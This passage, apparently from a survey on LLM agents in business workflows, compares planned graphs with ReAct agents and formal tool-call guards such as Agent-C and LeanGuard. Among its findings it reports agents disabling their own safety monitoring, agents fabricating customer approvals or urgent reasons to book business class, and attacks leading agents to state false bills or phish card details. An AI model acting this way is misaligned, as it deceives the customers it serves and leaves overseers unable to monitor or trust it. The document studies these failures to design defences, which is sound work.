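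Tools also create work for an orchestrator that a simple conversation does not. Balaji and colleagues' orchestrator, for example, helped GPT-4o mainly when a tool failed or information was missing. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still be useful for work with tools and outside records. Their result is therefore better evidence about guiding a customer through questions than about paying a refund.

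On Telecom, Kang and colleagues checked whether the agent followed every required step as well as whether it solved the problem. The unguided agent did both in only 17.5% of runs, compared with 56.2% for the agent with the tracker. Nobody has applied such a check to the travel, Zoom or insurance conversations.

### Running costs and the cost of the graph

STAGE usually cost more to run than a single agent, whereas LangGraph cost less. Each STAGE node has to produce a structured answer with evidence, and the coordinator may send back an unacceptable answer. On Telecom, the cost per case rose from $0.009 to $0.021 for Luna and from $0.045 to $0.319 for Haiku. With the graph, Haiku cost 15 times as much as Luna and its Pass^3 was 20 points lower, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of design. The tracker in *PolicyGuide* added about $0.40 to each conversation.

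Speed is harder to assess because Luo and colleagues did not make a controlled comparison of it. In the companion paper, an insurance conversation took 121 seconds on average with LangGraph and 53 with the whole flowchart in the prompt.

The two experiments did not test some of the usual reasons for adopting a graph framework. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) argues for LangGraph because it stores a case's state, pauses for human review and resumes after an interruption. The paper does not claim that LangGraph improves the model's answers. A company whose refunds wait two days for a manager's approval may need these functions even if the agent's conversations become a little worse.

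The experiments also did not measure the hours it takes to write and maintain the graph. Someone has to draw a flowchart for the prompt too, but the company can change it by editing text, while a new STAGE graph has to go through validation and review again. Luo and colleagues warn that a mistake in the graph would make the system enforce the wrong procedure in every case.

These costs matter more to some companies than to others. A bank that handles thousands of card disputes under one policy can spread the cost of a 26-node graph over them. For BRFkredit, the mortgage lender with more than a thousand listed processes, reviewing a graph for each one could cost more than the extra reliability is worth.

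## When a step fails: fixed plans against replanning

A step can fail even in a reviewed graph. The identity service may be down, or a receipt may not match the sale. Some systems then follow a plan made before the work started, while others let the agent decide what to do once it has seen what went wrong.

### Two designs and three refund claims

In the planned design, a language model or a person writes the whole job as a graph before anything runs. Each node is a call to a tool or another agent, and the arrows show which results each call needs. The plan can include branches, loops and error handlers, but only for events its writer thought of.

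In the other design, the agent has no graph and chooses each tool call after seeing the last result. Researchers call this usual agent loop ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

Suppose the refund company's plan runs V and E in parallel, followed by P and N, and the identity service times out during V. E finishes, but P needs a result from V, so the claim waits. If the plan has an error handler, the software might try V three times and then pass the claim to a clerk. A ReAct agent reads the time-out message and can retry, look for another identity service or finish collecting evidence first. It could also decide that a regular customer hardly needs checking and pay the claim without waiting for V.

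In another claim, a customer wants €80 back for a broken kettle, but the sales record shows a €30 toaster. No tool has failed, so an agent following a plan with no branch after E goes on to pay. If the plan includes a check of the claim against the record, the agent can refuse the claim. A ReAct agent can ask the customer about the mismatch without anyone having specified that step in advance, but only if it notices the mismatch.

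In a third claim, P times out after the bank has moved the money. Trying again would pay the customer twice, so both designs need to check the account before retrying. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this kind of recovery by running 36 workflows with and without a fault, and varying where the fault falls relative to a change in outside records.

Some systems combine the designs by adding a replanner, which rewrites the rest of the graph when a step fails. This resembles a change to a running case in ADEPT, except that a language model decides what to change.

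### Visible and silent failures

How well agents recover depends heavily on whether the tool reports an error. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which a chosen tool failed. The tool returned either an error message or a believable but wrong value, and the fault either cleared after one call or lasted. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, found another route, or sensibly gave up when there was none. The table shows average recovery rates for agents whose prompt warned them that tools might fail and suggested what to do.

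| What the tool returns | Fault clears after one call | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A believable wrong value | 28% | 18% |

A brief time-out at the identity service belongs in the top left cell, where retrying is enough. If the service has closed for good, the agent has to find another route or stop, and most attempts in the benchmark failed at this. The kettle claim is closer to the bottom row because nothing signals a problem. But the benchmark's silent faults are wrong tool outputs, whereas here the error is in the customer's claim and the sales record is right, so an agent that distrusted the record would make the wrong decision.

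When a task included a brief visible error, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49% to 75.5%, close to the 77% it reached with no fault.

Recovery advice does not always help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared it with a neutral reminder for agents using the software platform GitLab. In three comparisons, the advice changed success rates by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points, but the last two results are inconclusive because some data are missing. In a later test, a revised version of the advice raised the number of correct final states from 142 to 161 out of 192. A company should therefore test its own recovery instructions before relying on them.

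### A planned graph with 200 agents to choose from

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compares the two designs at the software company SAP. In its simulation, work starts when a business event arrives, such as a fault report from a factory. The system must then find the right specialist agents, call them in a workable order and combine their answers. Each of the 208 scenarios had fewer than 10, 20 to 80, or 200 agents available.

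In the graph system, a planner chose agents from short descriptions and arranged the calls to them in a graph. After each reply, a model decided whether to continue, retry with a clearer request or interrupt the plan. After an interruption, the system could replan by making a small edit or searching for agents again. The ReAct system used a single loop to find agents, call them and write the answer.

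In the failure scenarios, an agent's first reply is incomplete or ambiguous. For example, a specialist agent is asked how reliable a machine is because a factory is planning two weeks of continuous production. The agent describes the machine's present condition but leaves out the forecast, which it gives only after a second, more specific request.

The score was the share of expected facts in the final answer. With fewer than 10 agents available, the graph system scored 93.7% on failure scenarios and ReAct 98%. With the middle-sized set of agents, the graph system scored 68.3%, slightly ahead of ReAct. With 200 agents, the graph system scored 32% and ReAct 59%.

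Those last two figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 30 and 27 points either way that overlap widely. Dhanyamraju and colleagues also warn that they compared whole systems, which differed in how they searched for agents, planned and recovered, and that each size had different scenarios. So the results can't show that planned graphs recover badly in general, or that the number of agents caused the fall.

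Other figures suggest that much of the trouble arose before any attempt at recovery. The graph system's score also fell from 91% to 36% on simple scenarios, which did not test recovery. In the failure scenarios with 200 agents, it called on average only 28% of the agents it needed, and ReAct called 40%. Neither system could notice an incomplete reply from an agent it had not called.

The choice of model may also have favoured ReAct. The graph system used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each reply was good enough, while ReAct used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all its reasoning. Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest ReAct as the default for large collections of agents, partly because replanning can repeat a faulty search. That reason is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

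### AgentOrch: writing the whole workflow in advance

A stricter comparison gives both designs the same procedures and tools, and does not let the plan change during a case. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *AGENTORCH* from 650 workflows in Workato's automation software. They turned each workflow into a written standard operating procedure (SOP) and prepared several cases for it, 3,220 in all.

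In the planned condition, a model read the SOP and the descriptions of 64 tools, but not the details of any case. It wrote one complete workflow, which software then ran on every case without calling the model again. In the step-by-step condition, the model saw the details of the case and worked in a ReAct-style loop.

Half of the main score depends on following the expected procedure, including the order of the calls and the values in them. The other half depends on making the right changes to records and no others.

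| Model | Workflow written in advance | Step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.8% | 66.9% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

Every model tested did better working step by step than following a workflow written in advance, but the newest models gained much less. Their gain looks larger on a stricter measure, which requires both the records and the final output to be correct, regardless of the steps taken. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 Thinking succeeded in 32.3% of cases with a workflow written in advance and 55.3% working step by step.

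Liu and colleagues made a tool fail in 264 of the cases. Averaged over 31 models, planned workflows were already 32.2 points behind even when no tool failed, and 36.5 points behind when one did. The two groups of cases contain different workflows, so the failures may not explain the difference.

Many plans never ran properly because the model had written them incorrectly. When Liu and colleagues gave eight models feedback from test runs and let them revise their workflows, 641 invalid workflows became valid. Most had passed the wrong kind of value to a tool or referred incorrectly to the result of an earlier step. Checking software could have found the faults in all 641 before the first case, much as a soundness checker finds a deadlock. When three of the models revised their workflows using only that software's messages, they achieved about three quarters of the improvement they had made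 with feedback from test runs.

Invalid workflows explain only part of the gap for the best model, Claude Opus 5 Thinking. With planned workflows, 6.2% of its cases produced nothing that could count towards the score. If those cases had scored as well as the rest, its overall score would have been about 64%, still more than 4 points below its step-by-step score.

The planned workflows needed far fewer model calls. Claude Opus 5 Thinking made 650 calls to write them and 11,964 to work step by step. The difference in output was smaller, at 0.91 million tokens for the workflows and 1.30 million for working step by step, because each workflow is long. Each workflow ran only about five times in the test, so the saving would be greater for a company that uses one for thousands of refunds.

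Planning has this cost advantage only if the company reuses the plan. The SAP graph system drew a new graph for each event and called a model again after each reply. With 200 agents available, it used about 164,000 tokens per event, compared with about 66,000 for ReAct.

### More planning and more retries

An agent can also explore before it plans. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues tested this in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), using agents that write commands to operate business software directly. They compared a single agent with a pair, where one agent explored the system and wrote a plan, and the other carried it out. The 729 tasks covered ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab and ERPNext (business administration).

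| Model | Success, single agent | Success, planner and executor | Cost per task, single agent | Cost per task, planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 | $1.41 |

Planning helped Sonnet most on ERPNext, where success rose from 67.6% to 74.4%. The pair solved 24 tasks there that the single agent had failed, including 13 from the hardest group, where tasks involve several dependent steps. The planner could read the field definitions first and notice, for example, that a field's label contradicted its internal name. But the net gain was only about 14 tasks, so the pair must also have failed about 10 that the single agent had solved. With Opus, planning lowered success on GitLab from 80.2% to 76.1%.

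Separate planning therefore seems worth trying for long jobs with a weaker model, but hard to justify for routine ones. The single agents also coped well with many errors that nobody had planted. One agent ordering an iPad sent badly formatted requests and tried addresses that did not exist. It then saved the request in a file, tried other addresses and completed the order. On ServiceNow, Bechard and colleagues found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, which suggests that single errors seldom decided the result.

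Adding recovery functions can make an agent slower without making it more accurate. Mittal (2026), in *ChromaFlow*, expanded an agent's planning and recovery functions and tested it on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Correct answers fell from 29 to 27, log entries about time-outs rose from 769 to 939, and the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. In a later run with stricter controls, including a check that the search service was working, the agent got 30 right.

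Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, but with so few questions, a difference of two could easily be chance. The rise in time-outs and cost is better evidence against the extra machinery. Mittal explains that retrying helps with a temporary fault, but only wastes time if a file is missing or a service is unavailable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in another test, ReliabilityBench, an agent designed to reflect on its own mistakes was less robust than plain ReAct under combined stress.

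### Exceptions that nobody listed

A designer can plan for a time-out in advance, along with most of the task failures and missed deadlines in the exception patterns for flowcharts. Other events are harder to foresee, such as the manufacturer recalling the kettle as a fire hazard while a claim is open. The company may then owe every owner a refund, with or without a receipt, and want the kettles back. An agent following the planned graph would have no branch for this and would refuse a customer who lost the receipt. A ReAct agent that reads about the recall might pay the refund, but it would be making up company policy.

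The benchmarks mostly test failures that someone listed in advance. In AgentOrch, a tool fails only where the original workflow already has an error handler, and the SOP describes what to do. This tests whether the agent follows written instructions for handling an error. An agent that sensibly retried the step would lose marks if the reference workflow did not include a retry.

Zhu and colleagues and the SAP researchers chose the failures in advance but did not tell the agents which one would occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also uses preset faults, of four kinds: a time-out, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a growing set of benchmarks that inject tool failures.

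The errors in the iPad order are closer to the unforeseen kind because they arose from the agent's own work. A program could still score the task, since the goal stayed the same and only the final order mattered. The recall changes the goal, so someone must decide what the company should have done before a program can score the agent's response.

None of these experiments shows whether planned graphs or ReAct agents handle such cases better. A company could begin to find out by collecting old claims that its procedure did not cover and running both designs on them with the original outcomes hidden. Experienced clerks could then judge the results without knowing which design produced them, and they should be free to prefer an agent that stopped and asked for help.

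## Free planning inside enforced rules

An agent that can work around a closed identity service can also pay a customer without checking who they are. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that leaves the plan to the language model but blocks any tool call that would break a written rule. The agent has no graph to follow and may call its tools in any order the rules allow, much like a clerk working under a Declare model.

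### "Verify before paying" as an Agent-C rule

Agent-C's rule language has five basic forms. Before and After make one tool call depend on an earlier or later one, as precedence and response do in Declare. Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order, Exists requires a call to occur at least once, and Forall restricts the values in every call to a tool. Developers can join rules with "and", "or" and "not".

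In this style, the refund company could write its rule as follows:

`before(pay(order=o), True, f:verify_identity(email=.*), output(f) == state(owner(o)))`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pay(order=o) | The call that the rule restricts |
| True | The rule applies to every such call |
| f:verify_identity(email=.*) | A call that must have come earlier, with any email address |
| output(f) == state(owner(o)) | That earlier call returned the customer who owns the order |

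In Declare, even a failed identity check satisfied "V before P". This version requires the check to have returned the owner of the order, so the agent can't verify one customer and then pay a refund on another customer's order. Agent-C looks up the owner with a small read-only function that the tool's developer supplies.

The software then translates the rule into first-order logic:

∀t (tool(t) = pay → ∃s (s < t ∧ tool(s) = verify_identity ∧ output(s) = owner(order(t))))

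Whenever the agent pays on an order, an earlier identity check has returned the owner of that order.

Agent-C checks each proposed call with Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Agent-C gives Z3 the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call, and Z3 checks whether the case could still reach an end that satisfies every rule. Because Z3 considers all the rules at once, it should also catch hidden dependencies, such as the fraud referral that ruled out a later payment. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 confirms that the case can still satisfy every rule, so it also blocks the call if Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer.

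### One blocked payment

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1042, and the agent immediately proposes pay(order=1042). The trace contains no identity check, and no later action can put one before this payment. Z3 therefore finds no acceptable continuation, and Agent-C blocks the call before it reaches the bank.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can then delete the text back to the name of the tool and have the model continue from there, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. This requires the probabilities of all the possible next words, which sellers of closed models do not reveal, so with a closed model Agent-C throws away the whole call and prompts the model again with the full input. On airline tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, deleting used 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again.

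Suppose the model now calls verify_identity, which returns customer 77. Agent-C then allows a new payment call if the database lists customer 77 as the owner of order 1042, and blocks it again if the database lists someone else. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the agent's context, and the agent can then ask the customer for other details or hand over to a person.

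Something similar happened in one test, when a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3 8B tried to open the order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked the customer up by name and zip code and completed the exchange.

### Retail and airline results

Kamath and colleagues wrote τ-bench's policies as Agent-C rules, then tested five models on the benchmark's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared Agent-C with unrestricted agents, which had the policy only in their prompt. With the three open-weight models, they also tried two other guards. AgentSpec checks calls against hand-written rules, and DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge.

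Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent kept to the policy. Useful completion ("utility" in the paper) is the share of runs in which it kept to the policy and completed the task. The table leaves out Qwen3 14B and DynaGuard.

| Domain and model | Conformance, unrestricted | Useful completion, unrestricted | Useful completion, AgentSpec | Useful completion, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
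| Retail, Qwen3 8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Retail, Qwen3 32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | Not tested | 73.6% |
| Airline, Qwen3 8B | 34.7% | 12.0% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3 32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | Not tested | 43.5% |
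| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | Not tested | 42.8% |

Conformance with Agent-C was 100% for every model in both domains. Agent-C is designed to guarantee this for the rules it enforces, so useful completion is more informative. Agent-C had the highest useful completion rate in every case except the airline tasks with Qwen3 32B, where AgentSpec did slightly better. Agents using DynaGuard usefully completed only 7% to 10% of retail tasks, fewer than the unrestricted agents.

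The paper's count of useful completions favours the guards because an unrestricted agent that completes a task but breaks a rule scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of its unrestricted retail runs, and it may have completed the task in some of them. Its completion rate, counting runs that broke a rule, was therefore between 76.5% and 83.5%, so Agent-C's 80.5% could be a gain or a loss. The stricter count is reasonable for a company that would have to reverse an improper refund anyway.

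Agent-C's advantage is clearer when customers try to cheat. In 17 additional retail tasks, a simulated customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 tasks, even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, none of the models carried out a forbidden request in either domain.

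The checks also take time. With Qwen3 32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules so far, any tool call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. They also prove that every run that ends normally complies as a whole. Both results cover only the stated rules and the recorded data, so an agent can satisfy every rule and still misjudge a receipt or give the customer false information.

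The proofs assume that the data from the tools is consistent and that no other process changes it. In a real company, a clerk could cancel an order between Agent-C's check and the agent's payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing any rule that depends on earlier events.

Some of the evidence Agent-C checks comes from the model itself. τ-bench requires the customer's explicit approval before an agent changes an order, so the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record the approval. The rule checks only that the agent made this call, so an agent can satisfy it by recording an approval the customer never gave. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of invention in *MENTOR*, where agents made up an urgent reason for a trip and then tried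 to book business class.

### LeanGuard and proved policy code

The design in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) keeps approvals outside the agent's control. The customer confirms each change on a separate screen, and the approval is valid once, for that exact change. Text from the agent or a tool does not count as approval.

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which developers can also prove statements about their code. For each proposed call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the company's data and allows the call only if all four of these conditions hold:

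- A rule permits this kind of action.
- The call meets every requirement that applies, such as ownership of the order.
- No rule forbids it.
- No data needed for the decision is missing or malformed.

The researchers prove that the program's decision always matches the formal meaning of the rules. The proof covers the decision code that actually runs, so a programming error in that code can't let a forbidden call through. But LeanGuard's rules can refer only to the present and the past, so LeanGuard would miss the hidden dependency between a fraud referral and a later payment, which Agent-C's solver should catch.

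Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark used in the bank's experiment. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, but with LeanGuard they carried out none.

| Guard | Task success, all domains | Task success, retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| LeanGuard, refusal only | 68.9% | 65.3% |
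| LeanGuard, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 66.0% |

This benchmark scores task success separately from compliance, so it avoids the problem with Agent-C's figures. The guard slightly reduced task success. The overall drop was not statistically significant when the agent received an explanation, but retail success still fell by about 8 points.

LeanGuard can also look for a corrected version of a refused call. It tries up to 32 small changes and returns the first it can prove the policy allows. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, and the search repaired 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search only on recorded cases, so the agents never received the repairs. A repair that the policy allows may differ from what the customer wants, so a customer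 who asked for a refund to PayPal should probably hear about the change before it is made.

### Temporal logic with rejected choices

Rules can also make an agent more efficient. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Amazon Web Services that learns the grammar of a query language from examples and documentation. At each step, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing one or returning the final version. If its choice would break a rule written in temporal logic, the software rejects it and has the model choose again, a method called rejection sampling.

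Several of the rules prevent wasted work. For example, the agent may not test the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed. Another requires it to return a grammar when it reaches its time limit, which was 120 minutes in the experiment. Without these efficiency rules, the agent averaged 461 minutes on Amazon's CloudWatch query language.

The faster agent's grammars were about as precise, meaning that a similar share of the queries they rejected were really invalid. The time limit ensured that the agent finished, but for CloudWatch, its grammars caught only 18% of invalid queries, down from 56%.

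### Making the agent finish

That deadline works because returning a grammar is always possible. Most rules in these systems only forbid actions, so an agent can obey them by doing nothing, as with the first two refund rules. A company can add a duty, such as "every payment needs a later notice", but a guard that only blocks calls can't enforce it, because the agent breaks the rule by stopping without sending the notice, which leaves no call to block.

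*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates temporary from permanent violations, as Declare does, and blocks only calls that would cause a permanent one. Agent-C checks for outstanding duties when the agent tries to finish, but if it finds one, it ends the run with an error. The customer still has no notice, although the company at least knows it is missing.

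MENTOR goes further by treating "done" as a call that it can block. Before any cases run, software maps the process as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the tools may return any result the map allows. For each position, it marks the calls that would make compliance impossible and the calls that bring an open duty closer to completion. If an agent tried to stop after paying a refund, MENTOR would block the "done" call and advise the agent to notify the customer.

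Explaining a refusal matters because agents often repeat the refused call. Under LeanGuard without explanations, Qwen3.5 2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. With explanations, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases with explanations and 5.5% without. Even with explanations, most refused actions never go ahead, and many shouldn't, because the policy forbids them outright.

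A duty also has to allow for every proper way a claim can end. The earlier rule "P must occur" did not let the agent refuse unfounded claims, but "every claim must end in a payment or a refusal" would let it refuse every claim. If the bank's system is down, an agent that may not stop before paying cannot finish, so the company should also accept a handover to a clerk as an ending.

### Actions that no rule mentions

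Agent-C, like Declare, leaves the agent free to do anything that no rule restricts. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company writing rules about refunds would have little reason to mention its monitoring software, so those rules could leave an agent free to weaken it.

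LeanGuard reduces this risk by refusing any action that no rule permits. In its τ²-bench policies, though, one permit covers all of a domain's tools, so the agent may use those tools in any way the other rules don't restrict. General-purpose tools are the hardest to control this way, because one shell command can do almost anything. LeanGuard blocks a shell command when it can't determine what the command would do.

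Strict permissions can stop agents from doing legitimate work if the company grants too few. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the tasks that failed because of the restriction required a booking, a trade or some other change that the agents weren't permitted to make.

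Even then, the guard checked only tool calls. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. The agent changed no data in any of these attacks.

### Who writes the rules, and who finds the mistakes

In these systems, people or language models have to translate a written policy into formal rules, and the proofs do not cover this step. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the τ²-bench policies, then corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Two rules that were deliberately stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls. A rule that was too strict by accident could block just as many.

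Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. With these rules, Qwen3 8B achieved the same 100% conformance and 42.1% useful completion as with the hand-written ones. The researchers conclude that models can make formal rules accessible to non-experts.

In one of the paper's examples, the hand-written rule lets an agent open a customer's details only if an earlier lookup returned that same customer. The model's version, as printed, requires a successful lookup by email but then accepts any customer number, so an agent could identify one customer and open another's details. The paper describes both versions as correct. The researchers tested the model's rules only on ordinary tasks, in which customers have little reason to ask for someone else's data, so the identical scores are weak evidence that the rules are equally safe.

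Tests designed to break the rules would be more likely to expose such a gap. In MENTOR, one model writes the rules and another writes example traces, labelled as allowed or forbidden according to the original manual. Software checks whether the rules classify each trace the same way, and the models revise whichever is wrong, the labels or the rules. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the rules complete. Two models could misread the same sentence in the same way, so the refund company should also have an experienced clerk check the examples. As with the Declare rules, the clerk could judge single traces without reading the logic.

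Other mistakes appear only in use. When a rule is too strict, the log records the blocked calls, and a manager can review them. A rule that is too loose lets improper calls through without marking them, so someone has to compare finished cases with the original policy to find them. Sankar and colleagues had a language model do this for the 1,349 runs that LeanGuard had guarded, and it flagged 88. Some were false alarms, including 18 cases in which LeanGuard had correctly allowed roaming because the customer's line was abroad. Others involved requirements that the researchers had never turned into rules, such as not passing a customer to a human agent too early.

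## Combining a fixed process with agent judgement

Agent-C and LeanGuard block improper calls but otherwise let the agent choose its route. A company can instead keep a flowchart for work that always runs the same way and let an agent decide at chosen points. Professionals in the Declare workshop preferred this kind of hybrid. In STAGE, the bank's system, for example, agents judge the case inside each node while code picks the route. Other designs let agents pick the route too, or change it.

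### What a frame contains

Calvanese and colleagues call the general idea framed autonomy. An agent chooses its own actions within a frame, which is an explicit set of rules, goals and permissions that the organisation can revise. A frame can cover one type of agent, one process or the whole organisation.

A prescribed sequence settles the next step for the agent. The other statements in this table leave more open.

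| Statement | Refund example | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed sequence | Verify, collect evidence, pay, notify | How to do each step |
| Obligation | Tell every customer the outcome within 14 days | When to write, and what to do first |
| Prohibition | Never pay an unverified customer | Everything else about the route |
| Permission | The agent may approve refunds up to €200 | Whether to approve |
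| Goal | Pay valid claims and refuse unfounded ones | Which steps will achieve this |

Obligations and prohibitions rule out some plans, and the goal gives the agent a basis for choosing among the rest. Calvanese and colleagues note that BPMN and Declare leave the goal implicit. Designers normally use Declare's rules to restrict the order of work, without spelling out duties and permissions, although the rules look like prohibitions. Whether a rule states a duty or only restricts the order of work matters when someone has a good reason to break it. In *Autonomy in Business Process Execution*, a workshop paper that preceded the manifesto, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues want agents to be able to justify exceptional violations. For example, a refund frame could let a manager pay a stranded traveller while the identity service is down, provided someone records the reason and verifies the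 traveller afterwards.

With several agents, the company also has to decide whether the frame applies to each agent separately or to all of them together. Suppose it allows €10,000 of refunds a day and runs five agents. It can give each one a limit of €2,000, but an agent that reaches its limit then has to stop even if the others have money left. A shared limit avoids this, but each agent needs to know what the others have spent. Separate limits also reduce the damage if an attacker manipulates one agent.

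The manifesto is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The problems it lists as unsolved include how to obtain a frame from the people and documents that now hold the rules, which language to write it in, and how to check it against live data in large organisations' existing systems. Another is how to make an agent act on its frame, since giving it access to the text does not guarantee that it will. Calvanese and colleagues also leave open when an agent should hand control back to a person.

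The workshop paper concluded that business process management (BPM) lacked formal foundations for framed autonomy. De Giacomo and colleagues have since provided some, but a company still has to write its own rules for what an agent may do when handling refunds.

### CUGA FLO: agents around an existing workflow engine

*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) presents CUGA FLO as the first implementation of these ideas. Fournier and Limonad work at IBM and helped write the manifesto. Their software adds agents around a workflow engine, the program that runs a company's flowcharts, without replacing the engine.

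The engine still moves each case through the flowchart. When it reaches a marked point, it pauses and sends an agent the process model, the current state of the case and its history. The agent returns a result or recommendation, and the engine applies it and continues. A company can switch on three levels of agent involvement separately for each process:

| Level | What the agent decides | Possible use in the refund process |
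|---|---|---|
| Task | How to do one task | Assess a receipt |
| Branch | Which arrow to follow after a split | Pay or refuse |
| Flow | Whether to leave the normal route at a marked arrow | Send claims for a recalled kettle straight to payment |

At a split in the flowchart, software first evaluates the condition, such as "amount below €500". The agent sees the result, reads the company's policy for that split and chooses an arrow to follow. The software accepts only arrows that leave that split.

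Fournier and Limonad call a marked arrow a hook. When a case reaches a hook, the agent reads the hook's policy and picks one of seven interventions. The company also lists which interventions it permits in each process, and the software then checks the agent's choice against this list. The last column shows the list for the loan process in the paper.

| Intervention | Effect | In the loan process |
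|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | Follow the normal arrow | Permitted |
| SKIP_NODE | Skip the next step | Prohibited |
| SKIP_TO | Jump to any remaining task | Permitted |
| SWAP_NODES | Exchange two steps | Prohibited |
| TERMINATE | End the case immediately | Permitted |
| REMOVE_NODE | Delete a step from the flowchart for this case | Not listed |
| ADD_NODE | Insert a new task | Not listed |

The permission function in the paper's formal model is defined for every intervention, but the loan list leaves some out. A cautious company would treat any unlisted intervention as prohibited, as LeanGuard does.

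The policies that make up the frame are plain text files, which the agents read as instructions. Most of the frame therefore depends on a language model following them. Code enforces the list of interventions and the choice of arrows, but no code checks whether the agent has applied a policy correctly. Fournier and Limonad acknowledge this and suggest formal guarantees of policy compliance as future work.

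### Two loan applications

The loan process has three tasks: check credit, give the loan and send a rejection. An agent checks the applicant's finances and sets a credit score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.6 get the loan, and the rest get a rejection. For loans above 50,000, the branch policy raises the threshold to 0.75.

The only hook is on the arrow from the credit decision to the loan. Its policy concerns one applicant, number 4321, whom a regulation bars from receiving a loan.

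Applicant 23 scores 0.6625 and passes the credit decision. The agent at the hook chooses CONTINUE, and the applicant receives the loan. Applicant 4321 scores 0.82 and also passes, but the agent at the hook chooses SKIP_TO, jumps to the rejection task and records "regulatory policy restriction" as the reason. The rejection agent then cites the regulation and does not mention the credit score.

In the example, the company can keep the regulatory rule in its own file and change it without touching the flowchart or the credit policy, and an auditor can examine each separately. But a changed policy takes effect immediately, even for cases already under way. Two steps of one application may follow different versions, so the record needs to show which version applied at each step.

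These two runs are the paper's only evidence. Fournier and Limonad did not measure how often the agents follow their policies, nor did they compare CUGA FLO with another system or test it on a commercial engine. They ran the demonstration on a small engine built on LangGraph, and they expect companies to replace that engine.

The override is also a poor test of judgement because it compares an applicant's number with 4321. One line of code could do this without error, but CUGA FLO calls a language model every time a case passes the hook. A better test would use events that nobody had written into a policy, like the kettle recall.

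A fixed threshold also does not make the credit decision predictable if an agent sets the score. Payment history counts for 35% of the score. If the agent had rated applicant 23's payment history 0.18 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the total would have dropped by 0.063 (0.35 × 0.18) to below the 0.6 threshold, and the applicant would have been rejected.

### Whether the flowchart still holds

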